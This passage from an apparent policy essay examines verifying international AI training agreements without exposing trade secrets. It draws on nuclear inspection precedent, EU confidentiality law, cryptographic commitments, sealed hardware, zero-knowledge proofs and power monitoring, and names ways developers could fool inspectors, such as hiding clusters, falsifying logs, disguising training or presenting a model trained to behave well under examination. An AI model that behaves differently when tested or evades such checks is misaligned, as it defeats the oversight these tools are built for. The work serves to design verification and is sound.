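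The project recommended its approach in 1983. Inspectors do their regular work outside the cascade hall, where they check the uranium that enters and leaves. They may also enter the hall unannounced a limited number of times, to look for signs of enrichment beyond the declared level. The owners agreed to let inspectors in but kept the inside of the machines and much of their operating data secret. The inspectorates accepted that they would see the hall only occasionally.

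Specialists from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the IAEA pointed out that this bargain covered weapons-grade production and the theft of declared uranium, but not undeclared feed (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009, *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed*). An operator could bring in cylinders that no inspector had seen, enrich the uranium in them and remove the product. The books would still balance, because neither movement was in them. Even at 3.5 per cent enrichment, the product would be useful to a bomb-maker, since enriching it to 90 per cent takes only about a third of the work of starting with natural uranium.

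The IAEA responded by adding random inspections and an electronic "mailbox". The operator enters its cylinder movements in the mailbox as they happen, before it knows whether an inspector will come to check them. The IAEA tried the method successfully at Urenco's German plant in Gronau.

Unannounced visits also work less well at larger plants. The IAEA aims to detect the production of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within a month (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*). Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* that unannounced visits can catch this only where the operator would need about 20 to 30 days to make that much. That is likely only in small plants.

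### The panels at Resende

Brazil reopened the argument in 2004 at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, where a state company was about to start enriching uranium in centrifuges designed by the Brazilian navy. Brazil said it had spent 20 years of research and a billion dollars on the technology, according to MercoPress's *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004). The IAEA wanted a fuller view of the centrifuges to make sure nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

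According to Squassoni and Fite in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil said that its centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and this was supposedly the secret it wanted to protect. It reportedly worried that two hours' notice of an inspection would not be enough to cover them. In April 2004 it kept inspectors away from many of the components but let them watch uranium arrive at and leave the plant.

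In October 2004, Brazil let three IAEA inspectors see the pipes and valves at a nuclear plant but kept the rest behind panels. The inspectors were also to check whether the plant matched the design information Brazil had sent before building it, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). The head of Brazil's nuclear commission said the IAEA had stopped asking for "total and unrestricted access".

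In the compromise that followed, the IAEA accepted covers over the bearings in the plant's first module, a group of four cascades, and Brazil apparently agreed to redesign the casings for later modules. Squassoni and Fite add that the plan included extra seals, cameras or similar measures at the points where gas enters and leaves the cascades. The plant opened in May 2006, according to Daphne Morrison of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

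Resende also had a regional regulator, ABACC, the joint nuclear accounting agency that Brazil and Argentina founded in 1991, when both were turning away from military nuclear programmes. They modelled it on Euratom, particularly in its relations with the IAEA. In April 2004 Brazil's foreign ministry said that ABACC had already accepted the inspection procedures that the IAEA was still negotiating, according to EBC (2004), Brazil's public broadcaster.

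If the ministry was right, ABACC had approved limits that the IAEA then contested for another six months. The ministry's claim is weak evidence that ABACC was too lenient, because it comes from a government that wanted the limits approved. But it shows why a regional regulator's consent should not bind a global inspectorate. If the IAEA had been obliged to accept ABACC's view, it would have had no bargaining power.

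The sharpest criticism came from Liz Palmer and Gary Milhollin, writing in *Science*. In their article, reproduced by Iran Watch as *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, they point out that inspectors can measure only what goes into and comes out of shielded machines. The inspectors must then judge whether the missing amount is plausible, and in a commercial-size plant it could be considerable.

According to Los Alamos figures from 2010, a measurement error of 0.2 per cent makes the yearly balance uncertain by about 13 kg of uranium-235 in a plant with a capacity of 500 tonnes of separative work (the standard measure of enrichment effort), and by about 79 kg in a plant six times as large. The IAEA treats 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium as a significant quantity. Brazil planned for Resende to supply about one large reactor a year, which would put its capacity well below that of the smaller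 plant, so the objection is weaker there than for a large exporter.

Palmer and Milhollin also doubted Brazil's motive and thought it was probably hiding where the centrifuges came from. In 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge firm, whom Germany wanted to prosecute for selling blueprints to Iraq. Palmer and Milhollin cited evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. Other critics told the trade press that Urenco had tried the two-bearing design and dropped it as inefficient, which would have given Brazil little reason to guard it.

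The panels made this dispute impossible to settle, because a real trade secret and a cover-up look the same from outside. An AI agreement could let one or two experts, trusted by both sides, inspect a hidden object and report only whether it is what its owner claims.

### What EU law already provides

The AI Act requires some documents to stay on site, though the rule protects public authorities rather than firms. Under Article 78(3), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, law enforcement, immigration and asylum authorities that develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves, including systems for biometric identification and border control, must keep the technical documentation on their own premises. Market surveillance authorities must be able to see it immediately on request, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it.

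They may also ask for a copy, so the rule decides where the original stays but does not stop a copy from leaving the building. A developer that wanted its training code to stay on site would want the nuclear version, in which inspectors get access but no copy.

Under the European Commission's rules on fines, an accused developer can name outside advisers to read the unredacted file, including its rivals' secrets. The Commission decides how and for how long they may read it, under Article 8(3) of its 2026 implementing regulation. The Commission can give them electronic access or require them to read some or all of the documents at its premises.

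Nobody on the list of readers may be an employee of the accused developer. If a reader joins the developer, or another firm in the same market, during the investigation or the three years after it, both the reader and the developer must tell the Commission. The reader must also give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents and will continue to keep the contents secret. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from these readers if the likely harm to its owner outweighs its value to the defence.

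An inspectorate could copy this rule almost line by line, and the result would resemble the on-premises rule that bank supervisors already apply to international bodies. But the inspectorate could not use the rule as it stands, because it serves a developer defending itself and lets the developer pick the readers.

Holding the reading in Brussels would also not avoid Article 78(5), which limits whom the AI Office may share secrets with abroad. An official who shows a foreign inspector a confidential file has disclosed it, even if the inspector leaves without a copy. Until the Union changes the law or joins a treaty, it is easier for the developer itself to invite the inspectors, if its home government allows it.

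### Reading an AI developer's records

An inspector could do a good deal of useful work in a room with one computer, no network connection and no telephones. The table shows which questions an inspector could settle there using the main records.

| Record | What an inspector can learn by reading it | What reading cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and purchase records | How many chips the developer says it has, and where | Whether the chips are there, which requires a visit to count them |
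| Job records of a data centre | How many chips each job used, and for how long | Whether the developer described each job truthfully |
| Training code and settings | What the developer meant to train, and how it counted the operations | Whether this code produced the model now on sale |
| Evaluation reports | Which tests the developer ran, and what it found | Whether another tester would find the same |
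| Weights | The approximate size of the model | What the model can do |

This method works best for compute data. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, and its job records list 20,000 chips working for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. If each chip averaged 5 × 10^14 operations a second, the total is about 5.2 × 10^25, close to the declared figure.

The training settings give a separate estimate. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. With 500 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 5.1 × 10^25 operations. The parameter and token counts would be valuable to rivals, but the inspector needs to take away only the finding that two sets of records support the declared total. The developer's electricity bills, which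 are much less secret, could provide a third check.

An inspector cannot read weights in this way, because nobody can tell from a trillion numbers whether the model would help a user attack a power grid. The inspector has to run the model and ask it questions. This takes little equipment, because a model of that size is about one terabyte and would fit in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A couple of ordinary AI servers in the developer's building would be enough, though a large set of tests would need more servers or more time.

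Source code falls in between. An inspector needs no more than a day to read the part that counts operations, but a modern training system is far too large to read in full. Inspectors would need search tools and someone from the company to explain the layout, and that person could also steer them away from files the company doesn't want them to see.

### Staged evidence

The method's main weakness is that the developer prepares the room. The developer could load a weaker model onto the servers than the one it sells, or one trained to behave well under examination. Inspectors can test for the cruder substitutions by sending the same questions to the public product and comparing the answers, but they cannot do this for a model the developer has never released.

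Short-notice inspections are less useful here than in a nuclear plant, because rearranging a centrifuge hall takes time and leaves traces, whereas an employee can edit a job record in seconds. Unannounced visits are also unlikely to catch a forbidden run in progress. A cluster of 100,000 chips of the kind described above would complete 10^26 operations in about 23 days. Inspectors who visited on six random days in a year would have about a 32 per cent chance of arriving during the run. With 200,000 chips, the run would take under 12 days and the chance would fall to about 18 per cent.

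The mailbox system used at enrichment plants is a better model. A developer could enter a summary of each day's jobs in a sealed log on its own premises. It would have to decide whether to lie before it knew which days inspectors would check, and any lie would have to match the electricity meter, the purchase records and what staff remembered. A determined developer could keep one cluster out of the log, so inspectors would also need evidence from outside the company, such as records of chip sales.

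### Looking again, and remembering

An inspectorate that takes no copy may have nothing to look at a year later. Article 8(c) deals with this by allowing the privilege only if the information stays available. The same condition for AI would have to specify how long the developer keeps the records and the model, because a developer might delete an old version for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of storage.

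Keeping a file available for inspection is also no use if its owner can change it between visits. The IAEA may seal containers where its detailed arrangements with Euratom provide for it. An AI inspectorate could seal a disk in the same way and leave it in the developer's safe, or in the AI Office's, for both sides to open together. This would matter most if inspectors told governments that a developer had exceeded the limit and the developer denied it. A tribunal could then open the disk, whereas without it the governments would have only one party's word against the other's. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would serve part of the same purpose without a safe.

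Sealing information does not stop inspectors from remembering what they have seen. The inspectorate could limit what each inspector learns by dividing the work, so that the person who checks the chip-hours never sees the training settings. It could also ask for a developer's consent to each named reader, which would give the developer another veto. Choosing inspectors who know too little to profit from what they see would protect the secrets well, but those inspectors would also miss the evidence.

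Another approach uses an information barrier, which is equipment that measures an object and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. British and Norwegian experts spent three years studying how to verify nuclear disarmament, in which inspectors may have to confirm facts about weapons whose design they must not learn. They worked on an information barrier and held a managed-access exercise in Norway in June 2009 (UK government, 2010).

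The Los Alamos team proposed something similar for enrichment plants whose owners fear that monitoring data will leak. The instruments would stay in the plant and send the IAEA in Vienna a green, yellow, orange or red status light every day, and the inspection data less often. Boyer and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors who see only the light have no data to confirm that the instruments did the checking.

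## Checking facts about models and computing without the underlying data

An information barrier shows the inspector a green light but gives no evidence that the machine behind it worked properly. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied the similar problem of convincing someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. If their methods worked on the largest AI models, an inspectorate could check a developer's claims while receiving little more than short codes and yes-or-no answers. It would have much less to leak, and the developer or its government would have less reason to object.

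### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

The best-known physical use of the idea is in nuclear disarmament. An inspector wants to confirm that the object a country is about to dismantle is a real warhead, but the country must not reveal how the warhead works. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this in *Nature* in 2014.

*ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge proofs, describes one from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory that uses photographic film. The host country prepares two films that already carry the exact inverse of the picture a real warhead would produce, and seals them in boxes. It puts one box behind a reference warhead and the other behind the object under test, then irradiates both. A picture added to its inverse gives an even grey, so if the two objects are identical, the inspector sees two evenly grey films and learns nothing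 about the design.

A dishonest host could prepare one of the films to match a fake. The inspector therefore chooses which film goes behind which object, and the cheat works only if the inspector happens to put that film behind the fake. A cheating host has a one in two chance of passing one test, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten, if it prepares new films each time.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a working system that used neutron detectors without electronics, so neither side had to worry about the other tampering with a chip. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes prototype software for tracking warheads without disclosing sensitive details. It includes Russia's standard for making digital fingerprints, so that Moscow would not have to rely on an American one. No disarmament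 treaty has used either system.

The comparison proves only that two objects are alike. Inspectors still need a reference warhead they trust to be real, perhaps one taken from a missile they picked at random, and they learn nothing from the test about warheads in other buildings. The methods for AI have the same weakness.

### Commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size, from a single page to a terabyte of weights, into a short code called a cryptographic fingerprint, which is usually 256 bits, or 64 characters, long. The code changes if anyone alters the file, and nobody knows a practical way to rebuild the file from the code or to find a second file with the same code. A developer can therefore commit itself to a record without revealing it by giving an inspectorate the record's fingerprint.

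Suppose a developer keeps a log of the jobs in its data centre, divided into segments. Its software adds a long random number to each segment and computes a fingerprint of the two together. Without the random number, an inspector could guess the contents of short segments. If a segment contained only a chip count below 100,000, a laptop could fingerprint every possible count in less than a second and find the match.

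The software then combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single code commits the developer to the whole log. The developer sends the inspectorate only this code. If the inspectorate later asks for one segment out of a million, the developer shows it that segment and about 20 of the intermediate codes, and the inspector uses them together to recompute the final code. The inspector can read the segment in a controlled room, so even that segment need not leave the building.

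The two sides have to trust only the hash function, which anyone can study, and the date the inspectorate received the code. The method costs almost nothing. It discloses the contents of the segments the developer opens, and perhaps the size of the log and how often the developer adds to it.

A commitment shows that nobody has altered the record since the commitment was made, but the record may have been false from the start. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) points out that a fake training record is easy to make. A developer could claim that the training began with the finished weights. Somebody therefore has to repeat part of the calculation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes doing this on a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that is not connected to any network.

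The best demonstration so far, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), needs no separate cluster. Its software records a fingerprint of the model, the training data and the training program's internal state at every step, and repeats about 1 per cent of the steps while training continues. Hashing all the weights each time would be slow, so the software first condenses them into a much smaller set of numbers. Someone trying to cheat would have to change either a great many weights, which a repeated step would probably expose, or the condensed numbers, which would break the chain of fingerprints.

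Liu and Sharma tried this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the 2-billion model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The software detected added, removed and swapped training data almost every time the amount was large enough to matter. They also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but could only do so by ruining the model.

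Liu and Sharma wanted to make published research easier to trust, and their method would need changes before an inspectorate could use it. The checker needs the model's starting state and, to check the final model, its weights, so the check would have to run on the developer's premises. The largest runs also used only two graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). The most serious problem is that the software runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the part that signs the record, which is probably true of a student but might not be true of an intelligence service.

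### How many records to open

An inspectorate can check a log by opening a random sample of its segments instead of the whole log. If a share p of the segments is false, each segment opened has a 1 − p chance of being true, so the chance of finding at least one false segment in n openings is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 5 per cent of the segments are false and the inspector opens 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent.

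| Share of segments that are false | Chance of finding one in 60 openings | Openings needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 99.8 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 95 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 45 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 6 per cent | 2,995 |

The size of the log hardly matters as long as the log is much longer than the sample, so the method takes little work even for a large data centre. However, the formula depends on several assumptions.

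The developer must commit to the log before it knows or can predict which segments the inspector will open. The inspector must also be able to recognise a false segment. If inspectors spotted only half of the false segments they opened, the 95 per cent chance of detection would fall to 78 per cent. Recognising a false segment usually means running the job again, which is difficult because AI chips do not always give exactly the same numbers twice. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a checker who repeats a model's answers with the same random choices can still detect small departures from the declared set-up. It did not test speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a model by letting a smaller one draft its answers.

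The chance of finding false entries also depends on how the developer divides the log. If a log covered 7.2 million chip-hours and a million of them were secret training recorded as customer service, about 14 per cent of the log would be false. If each segment covered the same number of chip-hours, opening 20 segments would give a 95 per cent chance of finding some of the secret training. But if each segment were one job, the secret run could be a single entry among a million, and opening 60 segments would give a 0.006 per cent chance of finding it.

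Honest errors also cause mismatches. If a faulty chip makes one segment in 1,000 wrong, opening 60 segments will raise a false alarm about 6 per cent of the time, and opening 2,995 will do so about 95 per cent of the time. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya warns that a cheat could pass off real violations as malfunctions, while a government that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

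Above all, the log must cover all the computing. If a developer trained a forbidden model on chips whose work was never logged, the log could be entirely accurate, and an inspector who opened every segment would find no evidence of the model.

### Tests inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip can also produce an attestation, a statement of which software it has loaded, signed with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.

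Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this hardware to test a model that the tester never sees. The test itself runs like this:

1. The tester and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The sealed area starts from published software, creates a new encryption key and issues an attestation.
3. The developer checks the attestation and sends its model, encrypted so that only the sealed area can read it. The tester sends the test in the same way.
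4. The sealed area runs the test and releases one overall score, with an attestation that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test.
5. The score and the attestation go into a public register.

An inspectorate would receive the score, the fingerprints and the signature, but the model's weights and the test questions would stay secret. Customers could later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one that passed. This would make it harder for a developer to have a safer model tested than the one it sells.

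Schnabl and colleagues tried the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, after rounding its weights to save memory. It scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for a more precise copy on an ordinary GPU. The sealed area, on a rented Amazon server without GPUs, produced 1.84 tokens a second, while the GPU produced 202. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours instead of eight minutes and cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents, or about 48 times as much. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 21.7, but by the paper's own prices that is the figure for the Amazon server without the sealed area.

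Newer chips have removed most of this slowdown. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protection slowed a language model by 4 to 8 per cent on Nvidia's H100 GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent on a later Nvidia chip with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 per cent with the usual settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their lower figures are broadly in line with those from Chrapek's team at ETH Zurich.

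The harder problem is that an attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip, and the companies in these experiments are all American. China's government would have reason to suspect that Washington could make one of them sign a false statement, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on a signature it trusts. But the model would then be in several sealed areas, and a thief would need to break into only one. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware, and the paper cites examples from 2021, 2024 and 2025.

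The score can also leak confidential information. A score between 0.0 and 100.0 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about ten bits. A dishonest tester could write a program that hides part of the weights in the score, but extracting a terabyte this way would take about 800 billion tests. Extracting a secret of 1,000 characters, such as the developer's hidden instructions to its model, would take only about 800 tests. Developers would therefore want a limit on the number of tests, or a neutral expert to read the test program.

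### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does the same job without relying on a chip maker. The developer's computer translates a calculation into a huge set of equations that all hold only if every step was correct, with the secret weights among the unknowns. It then responds to random checks of the equations. A false calculation would almost certainly fail these checks, and the responses reveal nothing about the unknowns. The proof is a small file that anyone can check.

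*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tests of finished models. The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a passage of text or how it responds to toxic requests. The developer then commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer returns the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor learns the score and the model's general design, which the method treats as public.

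For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, making the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues timed the main parts of the calculation separately and added up the results, so a complete system may be slower. At that speed, a developer would need about 36 hours to make proofs for 1,000 texts one after another. The proof covers a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

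Proofs of this kind are useful for an agreement that requires tests, but they do not show how the developer trained the model or how much computing it used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes them from proofs that cover a single answer and proofs that cover every step of training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports times for steps of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small part of an existing model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a time for a single answer, using an earlier system called zkLLM.

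| What the proof covers | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One answer (zkLLM) | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds |
| A score on one text (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, added up from parts |
| One step of fine-tuning (*VeriLoRA*) | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| One step of full training (Kaizen, a 2024 system) | VGG-11, a small image model | About 15 minutes |

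At Kaizen's speed on VGG-11, a tiny model by current standards, proving 10,000 training steps would take 104 days. The largest models in these demonstrations have stayed at about 13 billion parameters since 2024, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more.

*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a shortcut in which the developer commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation, then reveals a few that the checker picks at random. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but each check discloses about 3.4 megabytes of weights and intermediate results. An inspectorate that ran thousands of checks would gradually collect the model, which it is not supposed to have.

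*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) raises another objection. Checking a proof of training normally requires knowing the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that would meet both objections. The developer commits to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During the run, the chips fingerprint intermediate results, and a device that the auditor controls fingerprints the messages between servers. The auditor then picks steps at random. For each one, the developer repeats the calculation and proves that it matches both sets of fingerprints. An error that affects at least 1 per cent of the entries in a result has a one in 10^20 chance of escaping notice if the auditor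 samples 4,605 of those entries.

The design needs the auditor's device because every fingerprint would otherwise come from the developer, which could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.

The proofs would also include a running count of operations, which cannot exceed a maximum the developer declared at the start. An inspectorate could confirm that a run stayed within an agreed limit without seeing the data, the weights or the method.

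Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly because the chips would have to give exactly the same result each time. They contrast this with an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that proofs of the older kind would multiply the cost by about 500,000. But nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the part of training that calculates changes to the weights, and they acknowledge that failure there could force a redesign. The design also does not yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, or models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, all of which leading developers use.

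### Measurements from chips and cables

An inspectorate could measure the hardware's activity rather than prove that a calculation was correct. A sensor takes the readings, a small program reduces them to an answer such as "training" or "not training", and the device signs the answer. The raw readings can stay in the data centre.

The best evidence comes from measurements of electric power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

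Chips also report their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these built-in counters to detect hidden training without slowing the chip down. But the developer controls the chip and may try to disguise its work. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a classifier of this kind was 98.2 per cent accurate at first, but between 43 and 87 per cent accurate on the hardest cases after the training was disguised.

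A power meter outside the operator's control may be harder to fool. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* concludes from a computer model that an outside meter can detect this rhythm and that hiding it is expensive. Nobody appears to have confirmed this with a large real training run.

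A program that is 97 per cent accurate can still raise many false alarms. If it mistakes 3 per cent of the chips serving customers for chips training models, it would flag about 300 chips in a data centre where all 10,000 were serving customers. Repeated readings would help only if the errors were random, but a particular kind of customer work might look like training every time.

A signature proves which device produced a reading, but the device may have been measuring the wrong thing. An operator could clamp the probe around the cable of a different chip, or extract the signing key and use it to sign invented readings. Inspectors would need seals, cameras or regular visits to guard against this. Because the readings also show when a developer starts a large run, which its rivals would like to know, the inspectorate should receive the answer after a delay unless it needs it at once.

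Cankaya's working paper describes a more ambitious system, based on a data centre's network cables. A simple device fingerprints all the traffic between a group of servers and the outside world, and only the fingerprints leave the building. They travel through a glass fibre that splits in two, so the developer sees exactly what the inspectorate receives and can confirm that the device is sending nothing else.

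The developer keeps the traffic. When the inspectorate later picks some fingerprints at random, the developer feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room in its own building, where each side has a computer that repeats the work. The inspectorate learns the outcome only if the two results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar design for the device on the cable.

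Both sides have to trust the guards and a few glass parts simple enough to examine under a microscope, but not each other's chips. Cankaya chose this approach because nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The neutron detectors of 2016 used no electronics.

A little information could still leak, because if the inspectorate's computer deliberately gave a wrong answer, the absence of a result would reveal one bit. One such fault a day would reveal about 46 characters of text in a year, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation if either side exceeds it. He hopes the system would cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The design is a draft, and he invites experts to point out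 mistakes.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a data centre can divide the work of answering customers into separate compartments but cannot divide the training of a leading model this way. It suggests that an inspectorate might rule out such training by confirming only that groups of chips exchange little data, which would reveal almost nothing about what each group computes.

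### Computing that nobody declared

Fingerprints, sealed tests and mathematical proofs can show that a record is consistent, but not that it is complete. A developer could give valid proofs for one cluster and train a forbidden model on another. Taps and power meters help a little more because they register everything on their cables, whether or not the developer declared it, but they only cover the sites where they are installed.

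*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) holds that an agreement with a computing limit must verify all computing capacity above that limit. This would require a very accurate count of chips. A chip that averages 5 × 10^14 operations a second completes about 7.8 × 10^21 operations in 180 days, so fewer than 13,000 uncounted chips could carry out a run of 10^26 operations in that time. If the agreement covered 5 million such chips, the count would have to be accurate to within about 0.25 per cent.

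*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, finds that even under pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify many agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes tracking chips from the factory so that none go uncounted.

To check facts about computing, inspectors would need to know how many chips each manufacturer made, who bought them and where they went. Those sales records are business secrets too, and most belong to companies that do not develop leading models. Even if an inspectorate persuaded developers to prove their claims without handing over any data, it would still need a secure way to receive ordinary confidential files from chip makers.

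## One training run followed from developer to inspectorate

An AI inspectorate would have to combine ordinary confidential files, reading rooms and mathematical proofs in one system. Researchers have published several designs since 2025, which share much of the same technology but handle secrets very differently.

### How published designs handle secrets

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker and colleagues from the American research institute RAND, proposes requiring firms to declare which large sets of chips they own and what they use them for. Baker and colleagues consider ownership less sensitive than use. A hostile state could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. Declarations of use would include the weights, the training data and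 the code. These would go into computers whose security both sides had checked, and only a small result, such as "compliant", could come out.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, from an Oxford team, proposes putting such computers in a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together. The developer's own data centre would produce fingerprints of its data, and the neutral one would use them to confirm that it had received the real data before running any tests. The paper estimates that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Its lead author, Harack (2026), argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. However, a neutral data centre would hold rival developers' secrets in one place, and intelligence services would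 try hard to get in.

The most detailed design is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The government concerned would report each of these smaller runs to a technical body before it began, and give the body's inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors could read the code and data at the training site, where a log would record what they opened, but they could not take data or storage devices away.

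The draft protects secrets much less after that. The technical body may ask for copies of the model, including the finished one, and must pass everything it receives or produces to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered. Scher and colleagues believe that both governments will insist on checking compliance for themselves, and they are probably right. But a European developer's files would then go to the home governments of its strongest competitors. If each of the five holders (the developer, its regulator, the technical body and the two governments) again has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 9.6 per cent.

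The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. Every member of an executive council must agree to each inspection. The council at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the clause is modelled, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours.

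These designs barely cover regional regulators. Baker and colleagues explicitly leave aside which organisations should carry out the verification. The Oxford team does discuss whether an international institution is desirable, and whether verification should be direct or indirect. The draft treaty's articles on training, chips and inspections place every duty on states. Only states could sign it as written, so the EU, unlike Euratom in 1973, could not join in its own right.

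Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, including these three. Seven provide for on-site inspectors, seven for a register of chip locations, six for challenge inspections, and four for cryptographic proofs of training. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. How a file would get from Brussels to an international body therefore has to be inferred from EU law and the nuclear precedent.

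### An invented training run

The following case is invented. A developer based outside the EU plans to train a model and sell it in the EU. It rents, for 90 days, 20,000 of the 50,000 chips in a European cloud company's EU data centre. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, close to the speed of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. The chips average 40 per cent of that speed, a share called utilisation, because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

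The total computing is:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

= 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400)

≈ 6.2 × 10^25

Suppose the EU and the developer's home country have joined an agreement that requires developers to declare runs above 10^25 operations and forbids runs above 10^26. This run is legal, but the developer must declare it. It passes 10^25, which is also the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, after about 14.5 days. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, it would pass the legal limit after about 35 hours and finish at 62 times that limit.

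Inspectors can count chips and days fairly easily, so utilisation is the figure most open to dispute. At 100 per cent utilisation, the same chips would perform about 1.56 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is over the limit. The run is legal if average utilisation is below about 64 per cent. The inspectors therefore need only be confident that utilisation was well below 64 per cent, and not the exact figure, which a rival could use to judge how efficient the developer's software is.

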